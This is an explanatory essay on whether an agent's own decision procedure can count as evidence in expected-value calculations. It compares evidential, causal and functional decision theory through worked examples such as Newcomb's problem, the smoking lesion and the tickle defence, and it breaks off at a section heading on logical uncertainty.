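# Can an Agent's Own Decision Procedure Count as Evidence in Its Expected-Value Calculations?

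## What does it mean to treat a decision procedure as evidence?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The standard advice is to weight the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and take the option with the highest average. Usually those probabilities concern the outside world, such as the weather, a price or the course of an illness. Sometimes they also depend on facts about the agent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point to two ways this can happen. An agent's choice carries information about what similar agents will choose and about what an accurate predictor has already concluded about the agent.

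An agent's decision procedure is the rule or algorithm that turns its preferences and inputs into a choice, which is the procedure's output. The inputs are everything the procedure receives when it runs, including observations, memories and the description of the problem. If the procedure is deterministic, anyone who runs it with the same preferences and inputs will get the same output, including a predictor who works through it on paper. Treating a decision procedure as evidence means letting a fact about the procedure, such as what it outputs, change the probabilities the agent uses to decide. Whether that is legitimate depends a good deal on which fact is used, and several are easy to confuse.

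### Expected utility, evidential and causal

An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. It is hard to say which probabilities to use. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. For her, passing after a dull evening of study has a utility of 1, and failing after one has a utility of −8. Passing after a fun evening has a utility of 5, and failing after one has a utility of −2. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so studying looks pointless.

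She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing, say from 20% to 90%. With those figures, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

The 90% here is a conditional probability, the probability of a state S given an act A. Its definition is P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), which makes sense only when P(A) is above zero. Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts conditional probabilities straight into the average. Writing u for the utility of an act in a state, and summing over all the states:

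EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

An agent who follows EDT picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

Conditional probabilities register every correlation, whatever its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable without doing anything to bring it about. Causal decision theorists think a choice should answer only to what an act brings about. David Lewis's version of causal decision theory (CDT) sums over what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now:

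CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The probability of K is not conditional on A, so an act's score does not rise because the act is a good sign. Other versions of CDT use the probability of a counterfactual conditional. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. These versions of CDT give the same answer in both of the following cases.

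### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of conflict in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would one-box, and left it empty if it predicted she would two-box.

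| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Given that she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the EDT value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so the EDT value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

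In the CDT calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her act cannot change what is in the box, so the same p applies to both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is.

Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply with an argument that Schwarz illustrates with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because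 they chose well. Similarly, business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class did not make them rich.

### The smoking lesion

Many people's intuitions go the other way in a second case, Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose cancer occurs exactly when the lesion is present, smoking is worth +10 to the agent, and cancer is worth −100. The probability of the lesion is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining.

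Simple conditioning gives 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 for smoking and −0.2 × 100 = −20 for abstaining, so it favours abstaining. CDT uses the same probability of the lesion, q, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 10 − 100q and abstaining −100q, so smoking is better by 10 for every q. Schwarz observes that on the evidential calculation it should make no difference to the agent whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates it, which is odd when she is sure that quitting cannot protect her. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who already notices her own craving learns nothing more about the lesion by acting on it.

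Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have the same structure, apart from the sizes of the prizes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit Gibbard and Harper with observing that renaming the parts of one problem turns it into the other: the disposition to take two boxes becomes the lesion, the empty box becomes the cancer, and the thousand dollars becomes the pleasure of smoking. An agent who considers only correlations will therefore one-box and abstain from smoking, while an agent who considers only the causal effects of the act will two-box and smoke. Many people would like to one-box and smoke, a combination that neither approach recommends.

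Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to think that this combination is more than wishful thinking. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments well in advance: one to take one box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer develops. She would accept the first because it makes the million far more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. The cases therefore differ by her own causal standards, since the predictor worked out what she would decide and the lesion did not. This suggests that describing the problem in terms of acts and correlations leaves something out. It doesn't prove that she should take one box once the boxes are in front of her, because under CDT it can be rational to make the commitment and still irrational to take one box at that point.

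### Conditioning, intervening and screening off

The disagreement is easier to see in a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the smoking lesion, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from smoking and cancer to the agent's utility. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the content of the opaque box, and from the act and the box to her winnings. Neither graph has an arrow from the act to what the agent most cares about, which is cancer in the first case and the content of the opaque box in the second, but the two correlate because they share a cause.

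Conditioning on a variable means revising every probability as one would on learning that variable's value. The information travels along the arrows in both directions, from effects back to causes and then down to other effects. Intervening on a variable means setting its value and cutting the arrows that lead into it, so that only its descendants change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(A). CDT can also be stated by replacing P(S | A) in the evidential formula with P(S | do(A)).

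Counting people shows the difference between conditioning and intervening. Suppose the lesion world has 1,000 people, half of whom smoke. With the probabilities above, 400 of the 500 smokers and 100 of the 500 abstainers have the lesion, so 500 people have it in total. Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the smokers, 80% of whom have the lesion. Intervening means imagining that somebody makes all 1,000 people smoke. The number with the lesion stays at 500, so the probability is 50%. Under intervention, the expected value is therefore 10 − 50 = −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, which is again a gap of 10.

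The same count works for Newcomb's problem. Of 500 one-boxers, 495 face a full box; of 500 two-boxers, 5 do. If all 1,000 players had to make the same choice after the predictor had left, half of them would still face a full box, whichever choice it was. Their average winnings would be $501,000 for taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking one. MacDermott and colleagues add that an experiment to measure these interventional probabilities would have to assign the acts from outside, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Otherwise, the predictor would have predicted the assignments.

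A variable screens off two others from each other when learning its value makes them independent. All 500 people with the lesion get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Once the agent knows whether she has the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer. If she has it, smoking is worth −90 and not smoking −100; if she does not, they are worth 10 and 0. EDT now favours smoking by 10, the same margin as CDT. Likewise, if the agent in Newcomb's problem could look inside the opaque box, its content would screen off her winnings from the prediction, and EDT would favour taking both boxes, as CDT does.

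The two theories therefore differ only while an open path of information connects the act to the outcome by some route other than the act's own effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call the connection in Newcomb's problem an "information link" between actions and hidden states. It matters a great deal what this link passes through on the agent's side, and the word "disposition" in the graph is too vague to identify it.

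### Four things that could serve as the variable

The most familiar candidate is a particular physical act, such as taking one box on one occasion. EDT conditions on this act, while CDT intervenes on it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note that CDT needs a graph in which a single node represents the agent's action. They doubt that such a graph always lets CDT find the best action.

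Another candidate is which procedure the agent runs. She may reason evidentially or causally, and she may have a smoker's preferences or an abstainer's. This is a contingent fact about a brain or a machine. An outsider could discover it by inspection, and the agent might not know it, just as she might not know her blood type.

An agent could instead use the output of its decision procedure on these inputs as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this output to the result of a sum. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, though neither affects the other. A cosmic ray could make one of them display a wrong digit without changing the sum, and an agent's act can likewise differ from the output of its procedure. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) represents the agent's decision as the output of such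 a computation, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states the idea as a rule: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

The widest candidate is the policy, which maps every possible input to an output, including the inputs the agent actually receives. Her outputs on other inputs can matter when a predictor responds to what she would do in situations she may never meet. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw the million. If she finds the second box empty, she has probably lost the million because of what she would have done had she seen it full. Her output on the inputs she actually received does not explain the loss.

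Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a similar division in a 2021 conversation with the funder Open Philanthropy, published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. An agent can think of herself as a single physical instance and evaluate that instance's act, or as all her instances and evaluate one act for all of them. She can also think of herself as her policy. Demski thought someone could embrace deciding for all their instances without ever grasping the idea of deciding on a policy, and he recalled people who handled Newcomb's problem well and were then baffled by the transparent version.

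### "Which procedure am I?" and "What does this procedure return?"

Informal talk of "the kind of agent I am" conflates which procedure an agent uses with what that procedure outputs, and much of the confusion in the debate starts there. An agent can know either one without the other. A person can know the rules of long multiplication and the two numbers to be multiplied, but not yet know the product. Quite different procedures can also produce the same output, so somebody who watches a player take one box cannot tell from that alone whether she reasons evidentially or by the rule Arbital describes.

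Which procedure an agent runs and what that procedure returns are also different evidence about the world. Suppose the lesion works by giving its carriers a liking for smoking, as Yudkowsky and Soares model it. The population then contains two procedures, one with the liking and one without, and an agent who cannot inspect her own preferences does not know which one she runs. If she found out, she would know whether she has the lesion. She could not learn this by working out what the smoking-lover's procedure returns, because it returns the same answer whether or not she is the one running it.

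In Newcomb's problem, the relevant evidence is the output of the agent's decision procedure, which is correlated with the content of the opaque box. The agent may know every line of the procedure, but she doesn't know its output until she has finished thinking.

An agent also has more control over some of these facts than others. In the exchange, Demski argued that nobody can change her whole algorithm while running it, so evaluating alternative algorithms makes little sense, but that she does control, at least roughly, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the algorithm implements. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same distinction against the complaint that Newcomb's problem unfairly rewards irrational people. Agents may have no say in which procedure they have, but the claim that they have no say in what they choose is much stronger.

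Defenders of CDT can use the distinction too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before she meets the predictor, even though one-boxing remains irrational when the moment comes. The claim that she should cultivate this disposition is about which procedure it would be good to have, and does not settle what her actual procedure should output.

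Yudkowsky and Soares consider having an agent ask what would happen if she ran a different procedure, rather than what would happen if her procedure returned a different output, and find that this substitution fails. Its appeal is that a deterministic procedure's output is logically necessary, so supposing a different output means supposing an impossibility, while supposing that she ran a different procedure does not. An agent whose actual procedure is d might therefore imagine running some other procedure f. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem modelled d. If she changes only what runs in her own head, the prediction stays the same, and she loses the connection she wanted to represent. To keep it, she must imagine that everyone who models d predicts as though d behaved like f, so she is again supposing that d returned something it does not return.

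### The two disputes

One dispute is whether deciding by one's output is anything more than EDT. The argument that it isn't is that EDT already counts every correlation, and taking one box is excellent evidence that the procedure returned "one box", so the act already provides any evidence about the predictor that the output could. MacDermott and colleagues argue similarly that evidence about what an agent decides here and now is evidence about what agents like her decide in situations like this, and vice versa, so the difference between a physical and an algorithmic view of oneself appears irrelevant to an evidentialist.

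Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Their functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure, whereas evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *evidential decision theory* describes FDT as still using a causal counterfactual, but about a logical proposition instead of a physical event. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on that output, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't depend on it.

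This combines two changes, a new variable and a different operation on it, and an agent could adopt one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that conditions on the output, but they set it aside because they lacked a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a logical falsehood. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory grew out of the same discussions, is more sympathetic to conditioning. Replying to the post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai wrote of knowing of no strong argument for preferring FDT, with its logical counterfactuals, to the updateless theory. Anyone who argues that the output matters therefore has to specify which of the two changes makes the difference. The verdicts "one-box and smoke" cannot settle this alone, since an evidentialist who uses the tickle defence also hopes to justify smoking.

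The other dispute is whether the agent can leave the output, which she does not have yet, out of the calculation that produces it. The Newcomb calculations above did not use the probability that she would take one box. EDT used the chance of a full box given each act, and CDT favored two-boxing by $1,000 for any value of p. But EDT's formula requires each act to have a probability above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, point out that an EDT agent who is already certain she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, so her certainty about her own output leads her to take both boxes regardless of what else she believes.

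The choice also depends on what an agent means by leaving her own output out of the calculation. She might decline to assign it a probability but keep its connection to the prediction, in which case she compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. Or she might drop the connection as well and treat the content of the box as independent of what she is about to conclude. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so she takes both.

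## What does a choice reveal once preferences and inputs are known?

Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence in the early 1980s to show that EDT does not tell anyone in the lesion world to give up smoking. He assumed, as quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), that if the smoker chooses deliberately and rationally, the lesion causes her to smoke by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking come out best when she weighs her options. Suppose it gives her a craving. She can feel the craving before she decides, and can infer from it that she probably has the lesion. When she then lights a cigarette, she learns only that somebody with her craving acted on it, which was just as likely without the lesion.

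In this literature, a "tickle" is any sensation that reliably signals a hidden state. Eells relied on a "metatickle", a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which is more widely available. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument in formulas. Let C be the lesion, A the act of smoking, S the state the agent cares about (cancer) and T the metatickle.

1. The lesion affects the act only through beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
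2. The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. Cancer is linked to smoking only through the lesion, so P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and Jeffrey thought that by then she has already allowed for whatever her choice would indicate. Models that follow deliberation step by step can show whether she really has.

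The lesion numbers from earlier show the argument at work. Half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion. Now add a craving, which 87.5% of people with the lesion feel and 12.5% of people without it. Let 90% of those who feel it smoke, and 10% of those who don't, regardless of whether they have the lesion. In a population of 4,000:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
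| Craving | 1,800 people, 1,575 with the lesion | 200 people, 175 with the lesion |
| No craving | 200 people, 25 with the lesion | 1,800 people, 225 with the lesion |

The original percentages still hold, since 1,600 of the 2,000 smokers have the lesion. But among people with the craving, 87.5% of both smokers and abstainers have it. Under EDT, smoking is now worth 10 − 87.5 = −77.5 to an agent who feels the craving, and abstaining is worth −87.5. For someone who feels no craving but would still get 10 from smoking, the values are −2.5 and −12.5. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, as under CDT. Simple conditioning had favoured abstaining by 50 because it compared a group mostly with the craving to a group mostly without it.

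### Conditioning on every cause of the act

There is a general result behind this. Call the direct causes of a variable its parents. If an agent knows the values of all the parents of her act, then conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same probabilities. With Z for the parents and Y for any outcome:

P(Y | A = a, Z = z) = P(Y | do(A = a), Z = z)

The proof uses the rules for how information travels in a causal graph. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A node where two arrows on the path meet head to head is a collider. Information gets through a collider only if the agent has observed the collider or one of its effects. For example, a burglary and a power cut are unrelated until the agent hears an alarm that either could have set off. Information gets through any other node only if the agent has not observed it. If no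 path lets information through, the two variables are independent given what the agent has observed.

Take any path from the act A to the outcome Y. Suppose it begins by going backwards along an arrow into A. Its next node is then a parent of A, and because the arrow between them points away from the parent, the parent is not a collider. The agent has observed it, so the path is blocked. (If Y is itself a parent, she already knows it.)

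Suppose instead that the path starts along an arrow out of A. If it follows the arrows forwards all the way to Y, it represents an effect of the act. If it reverses direction, the first point where it does so is a collider downstream of A. The path would be open there only if the agent had observed the collider or one of its effects. But she has observed only causes of A, and in a graph without loops nothing downstream of A can be a cause of A. So this path is blocked too, and the only open paths are those through which the act affects Y. An intervention cuts the arrows into A, but those arrows had already stopped carrying information to Y.

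Once z is known, observing A and intervening on it give the same probability for Y. The joint probability of the variables in the graph is a product of each variable's probability given its parents. Intervening on A deletes the factor P(a | z) and leaves the others unchanged. With a and z fixed, that factor is a single number that appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P(Y | a, z), so it cancels. The table gives the same result. If somebody made all 2,000 people with the craving smoke, 1,750 of them, or 87.5%, would have the lesion.

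The agent does not need to know which of the facts she has observed are the parents. She can condition on everything she knows when she decides, because further facts that her act does not affect open no new path. But she does need to know the parents' actual values, and P(a | z) must be above zero for each act she is comparing. The second requirement can fail. The calculation for people with the craving worked because 200 of them abstained. If they all followed Eells's advice, none would abstain, and the probability of the lesion given craving and abstention would be undefined.

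### Why Newcomb's problem is different

Eells thought the defence also covered Newcomb's problem, and that a self-aware follower of EDT would take both boxes. The predictor must have relied on something about the agent. If that was her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, she seems to learn nothing more about the prediction from her act. The path rules appear to give the same result, since the only path from act to prediction runs back through a parent of the act that she has observed.

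But the rules apply only if the agent's probabilities fit the graph, and here they may not. Once she knows the parents, her remaining uncertainty about the act must be unrelated to her uncertainty about the prediction. This is reasonable in the lesion world, where whether someone with a craving gives in to it on a particular evening may depend on her mood or the price of cigarettes, neither of which has anything to do with the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, though, an agent who knows all her preferences and inputs may still not have worked out what they lead to, while the predictor has worked this out. The same unfinished calculation leaves her unsure about both the act and the prediction, so learning one still tells her about the other. Similarly, someone who knows how the two calculators work but hasn't done the sum can learn what one shows by looking at the other.

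Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.5 to her procedure returning "one box". Suppose also that her act will match the output and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given only her beliefs and desires, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.5. If we also condition on her taking one box, it is 0.99. So the last line of Eells's argument, P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), is false for her, even though she knows T completely.

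A craving is different because the agent can learn from it how likely she is to have the lesion, without predicting what it will make her do. She feels the craving and knows how common the lesion is among people who feel it.

One could repair the graph by adding a node for the output of her procedure, with arrows to the act and the prediction. The output is then a parent of the act, so the equivalence holds only for an agent who knows the output. She learns it by finishing her deliberation, which is too late to use it as a premise.

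Eells might answer that an ideally rational agent has no unfinished calculations, so she would know what her beliefs and desires lead to as soon as she knew what they were. But if nothing else influences her act, she then gives the other act a probability of zero, and EDT cannot evaluate it. The defence therefore works only if she remains uncertain about her act after learning her beliefs and desires, and if that uncertainty is unrelated to the prediction. Logical uncertainty about the output of her decision procedure doesn't meet the second condition, because that output is related to the prediction.

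According to Khan, Eells assumed that the common cause does not work by changing the agent's decision rule, because whatever made her rational, such as her training and genes, would have an overwhelming influence. But a predictor could look at the rule. If the agent is unsure whether she reasons evidentially or causally, taking one box is evidence about how she reasons, and therefore about the prediction. She could remove this uncertainty by introspection, just as a smoker can notice a craving, but she would still have to work out which choice her rule produces.

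### Agents who do not know their own desires

Even in the lesion case, the defence depends on the agent knowing what she wants. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Wolfgang Schwarz sees no good reason to require this self-knowledge of a rational agent. Under decision theory, she should choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires. She can do that reliably without being able to say what they are, much as people catch balls without knowing the equations of motion.

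Ahmed suggests that an agent who didn't know about her desire would discover it while deliberating, when she noticed that she was inclined to smoke. Schwarz replies that smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke. Once she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but by then she has made up her mind and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined.

Schwarz describes a case designed so that everyone in it can follow EDT. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. The agent does not carry the gene but doesn't know this. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and much prefers to avoid cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 200 to carriers and 10 to everybody else, with cancer at −100 as before. Carriers smoke, because 200 − 100 is better than 0. If nobody else does,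 a smoker is certainly a carrier, so the agent values smoking at 10 − 100 = −90 and abstaining at 0. Following EDT, she abstains and loses 10 units of harmless pleasure. Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent, but he is not fully convinced.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski raised a different objection to the standard problem. People with the lesion are supposed to smoke more, but they won't if they all follow EDT and EDT recommends abstaining. Demski's repaired version takes self-ignorance to an extreme. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot: smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10, and others, which value it at −1 because they dislike the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. Each robot's decision module uses the robot's utility function, but a separate belief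 module doesn't know that function and can't observe the decision module at work. On rare occasions robots smoke at random, so that the conditional probabilities are always defined.

If both kinds smoked equally rarely, smoking would be no evidence of being on the hunter's list, and smoke-lovers would want to smoke. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of being on the list, and they would want to stop. A commenter worked out the equilibrium between these cases. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others. They then make up 60% of smokers, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. Since almost nobody smokes, about half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, and abstaining is also worth −50. Smoke-lovers are therefore indifferent, and they hardly ever smoke. CDT gives −40 for smoking and −50 for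 abstaining, so causal smoke-lovers smoke. They are still destroyed, but they end with −90, while evidential smoke-lovers nearly always end with −100.

Demski took the example as support for an idea about what CDT is for. By the equivalence above, an agent that can condition on every input to its decision doesn't need CDT. For agents that can't, CDT cuts the links that full self-knowledge would have screened off. Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed, and leaves open whether the conclusion extends to other kinds of self-ignorance.

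In a comment on the post, Johannes Treutlein showed that the same ignorance can make CDT go wrong. His example keeps the robots and the hunter but changes the payoffs. Abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. Smoking is worth −100 to other robots. To a smoke-lover it is worth +10 if she is about to be destroyed and −90 if she isn't, because the pleasure comes first and a terrible illness follows. Smoke-lovers are always destroyed, so they do best to smoke. A causal smoke-lover gives herself an even chance of being one and calculates that smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so she abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever smoke, so if she smokes, she must be one and will be destroyed. That makes smoking worth about 10, so she smokes.

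Another commenter defended CDT's answer with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. In a kingdom with many evil people, someone who cannot tell whether she is good or evil would be reckless to pick it up. A real person might notice a warm feeling when she imagined wielding the sword and conclude that she was good, but the robots have no such feeling. It would be a tickle, restoring the self-knowledge that the example removes.

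Treutlein attributes the problem to an inconsistency: each robot calculates its probabilities as if it did not know its utility function, then multiplies them by utilities from that function. A consistent calculation would average over both utility functions too. Both kinds of robot would then reason identically, so smoking would carry no information about which kind a robot was. In Demski's version, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, against −50 for abstaining. In Treutlein's, it would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, against 0. EDT and CDT agree in both cases, so the examples are weak evidence for either theory. But they show that when an agent cannot observe a parent of its act, cutting the link to that parent is not the same as knowing its value, and can discard useful information.

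### Influences that bypass belief and desire

An agent who knows her desires perfectly can still be subject to influences that do not pass through them. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a case from Bas van Fraassen in which two very similar prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. Informing is better for each of them whatever the other does, but each regards her own choice as a sign of the other's. Even if self-knowledge removes this connection, van Fraassen adds, either prisoner might slip, deciding to inform and then staying silent or the reverse, and their slips are correlated. Because slips don't come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, introspection can't screen them off, and EDT still recommends silence.

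Eells and Elliott Sober reply that a rational agent should treat the direction of her slips as random. If she thinks something will force her act to match the other prisoner's, whatever she decides, then decision theory has little to offer her, and the more she thinks so, the less EDT's failure matters. Armendt answers that slips can be correlated and still leave her a good deal of control, so it is still appropriate to ask what she should do. Ahmed gives a better answer, which Schwarz accepts for a smoking version of the case. He says that she is really choosing between trying to inform and trying to stay silent. The hidden cause of the slips is a parent of the act but not of the attempt, so the equivalence holds again once the attempt replaces the act as the variable.

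*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a harder case. A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that she is so suggestible that she will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences her. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so she should go according to EDT. According to CDT, she should stay, because she is nearly sure there is none.

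Sobel grants Eells that continued deliberation would eventually make the agent's act independent of whether there is popcorn, but this doesn't help. As she sees that EDT favours going, she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn, until she is nearly certain of both. Going then gives her no further evidence of popcorn, but she has already come to believe in it without learning anything about the lobby. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the opaque one, so independence is enough to make EDT agree with CDT. Here the better act depends on whether there is popcorn, so the probability she ends up with matters.

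This is consistent with the equivalence, which requires her to know whether the signal flashed, but it counts against the hope that deliberation can replace that knowledge. She also has a reason to distrust her conclusion. If she goes to the lobby because of her own reasoning about evidence, her going is no longer a sign that the signal caused her to go.

### When the best option is to leave things alone

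In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022), Vassend argues that conditioning on common causes cannot always reproduce causal reasoning, even in cases that don't resemble Newcomb's problem. In the paper's example, someone who knows nothing about computers has one that usually works but occasionally freezes, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone. Vassend thinks she can see this without exact probabilities, from two claims: leaving it alone will not change the chance that it works, and tinkering will lower that chance.

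In Vassend's formal model, a component X normally follows a hidden state U, and the system works exactly when they match. Suppose U is equally likely to take either of its two values, and X matches it 90% of the time. Left alone, the system works with probability 0.9. If the agent forces X to one value, X no longer follows U, and the system works with probability 0.5. CDT represents both claims easily, since doing nothing leaves the original distribution unchanged and each intervention produces a worse one.

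Vassend argues that in EDT the claims become P(works | do nothing) = P(works) and P(works | tinker) < P(works), and that these conflict. The unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each act is, so one of them cannot equal the average while all the others are below it. Conditioning on background variables does not remove the conflict, whichever variables are chosen. Vassend also argues that it does not help to deny that agents assign probabilities to their own acts, because a rational agent's beliefs must at least be consistent with some such assignment.

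The proof has a gap, however. It multiplies each inequality by the probability of the corresponding act, and the inequality stays strict only if that probability is above zero. Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic, so they can be defined even for acts with probability zero. Both claims can then hold if the agent assigns probability 1 to doing nothing. The contradiction arises only if the agent gives tinkering a probability above zero.

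For that agent, EDT still ranks the options correctly. If she gives each of the three acts a probability of one third, the system works with probability (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.63. Doing nothing raises this to 0.9 and either intervention lowers it to 0.5. She has to give up the claim that doing nothing makes no difference to her expectations, but she can still conclude that she should do nothing. Vassend concedes that a single distribution with the act included in the graph gives this ranking. He objects that she reached it by comparing the undisturbed system with the system as she might disturb it, which is a causal comparison. If evidentialists may use any conditional probabilities they like, they could also set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to its probability under intervention, and EDT would no longer disagree with CDT.

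Vassend adds that giving up the claim has a drawback. If the computer has failed about once every three weeks, the natural probability that it will run through next week without failing is 2/3. On EDT the agent cannot just adopt that figure, because her unconditional probability also depends on how likely she is to start tinkering. But the record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it is most naturally read as evidence for the probability *given* that she leaves the computer alone, and an evidentialist can set that to 2/3 without an ad hoc exception.

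Conditioning and intervening remain equivalent in this example. Once the act is in Vassend's graph, it has no parents to condition on, so the two operations agree on 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.5 for each intervention. The example does, however, limit how evidentialists can use the result. The theorem guarantees that the two sets of probabilities match when the agent's beliefs fit the causal graph, but it gives her no way to arrive at those beliefs. If she has never seen anyone tinker with such a machine, she has no frequencies to condition on and will probably have to work out what tinkering would do from what she knows about how the machine's parts affect one another.

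## How can the output of a known procedure be uncertain?

The case against the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent having unfinished calculations. An ideal reasoner would have none, because she would know everything that follows from what she knows. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. If her procedure is deterministic, she could therefore never learn anything new from its output.

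The same assumption makes the definition of EDT look circular. Under EDT, the agent revises her probabilities for each available act as if she had seen herself perform it. Suppose she is logically omniscient and knows that she follows EDT. She then knows which act EDT selects on her inputs, so considering any other act means conditioning on something she knows is impossible. The revisions therefore depend on EDT's selection, which they are supposed to determine.

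The agent could try to break the circle by looking for an act that EDT selects when she already knows that EDT selects it. In Newcomb's problem both acts pass this test, because EDT can evaluate only the act she is certain of. Nor does it help to suppose only that she sees herself take one box, and not that EDT recommends it, because she knows that she follows EDT and would infer the recommendation from the act. She could still imagine a world in which she acts differently, which CDT models by cutting arrows in a graph, but that is not conditioning.

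An agent who does not yet know what her procedure returns avoids this trouble. She can give each act a probability between zero and one and condition on any of them. However, standard probability theory does not let her be unsure about something that follows from what she knows.

### Why logical truths have probability 1

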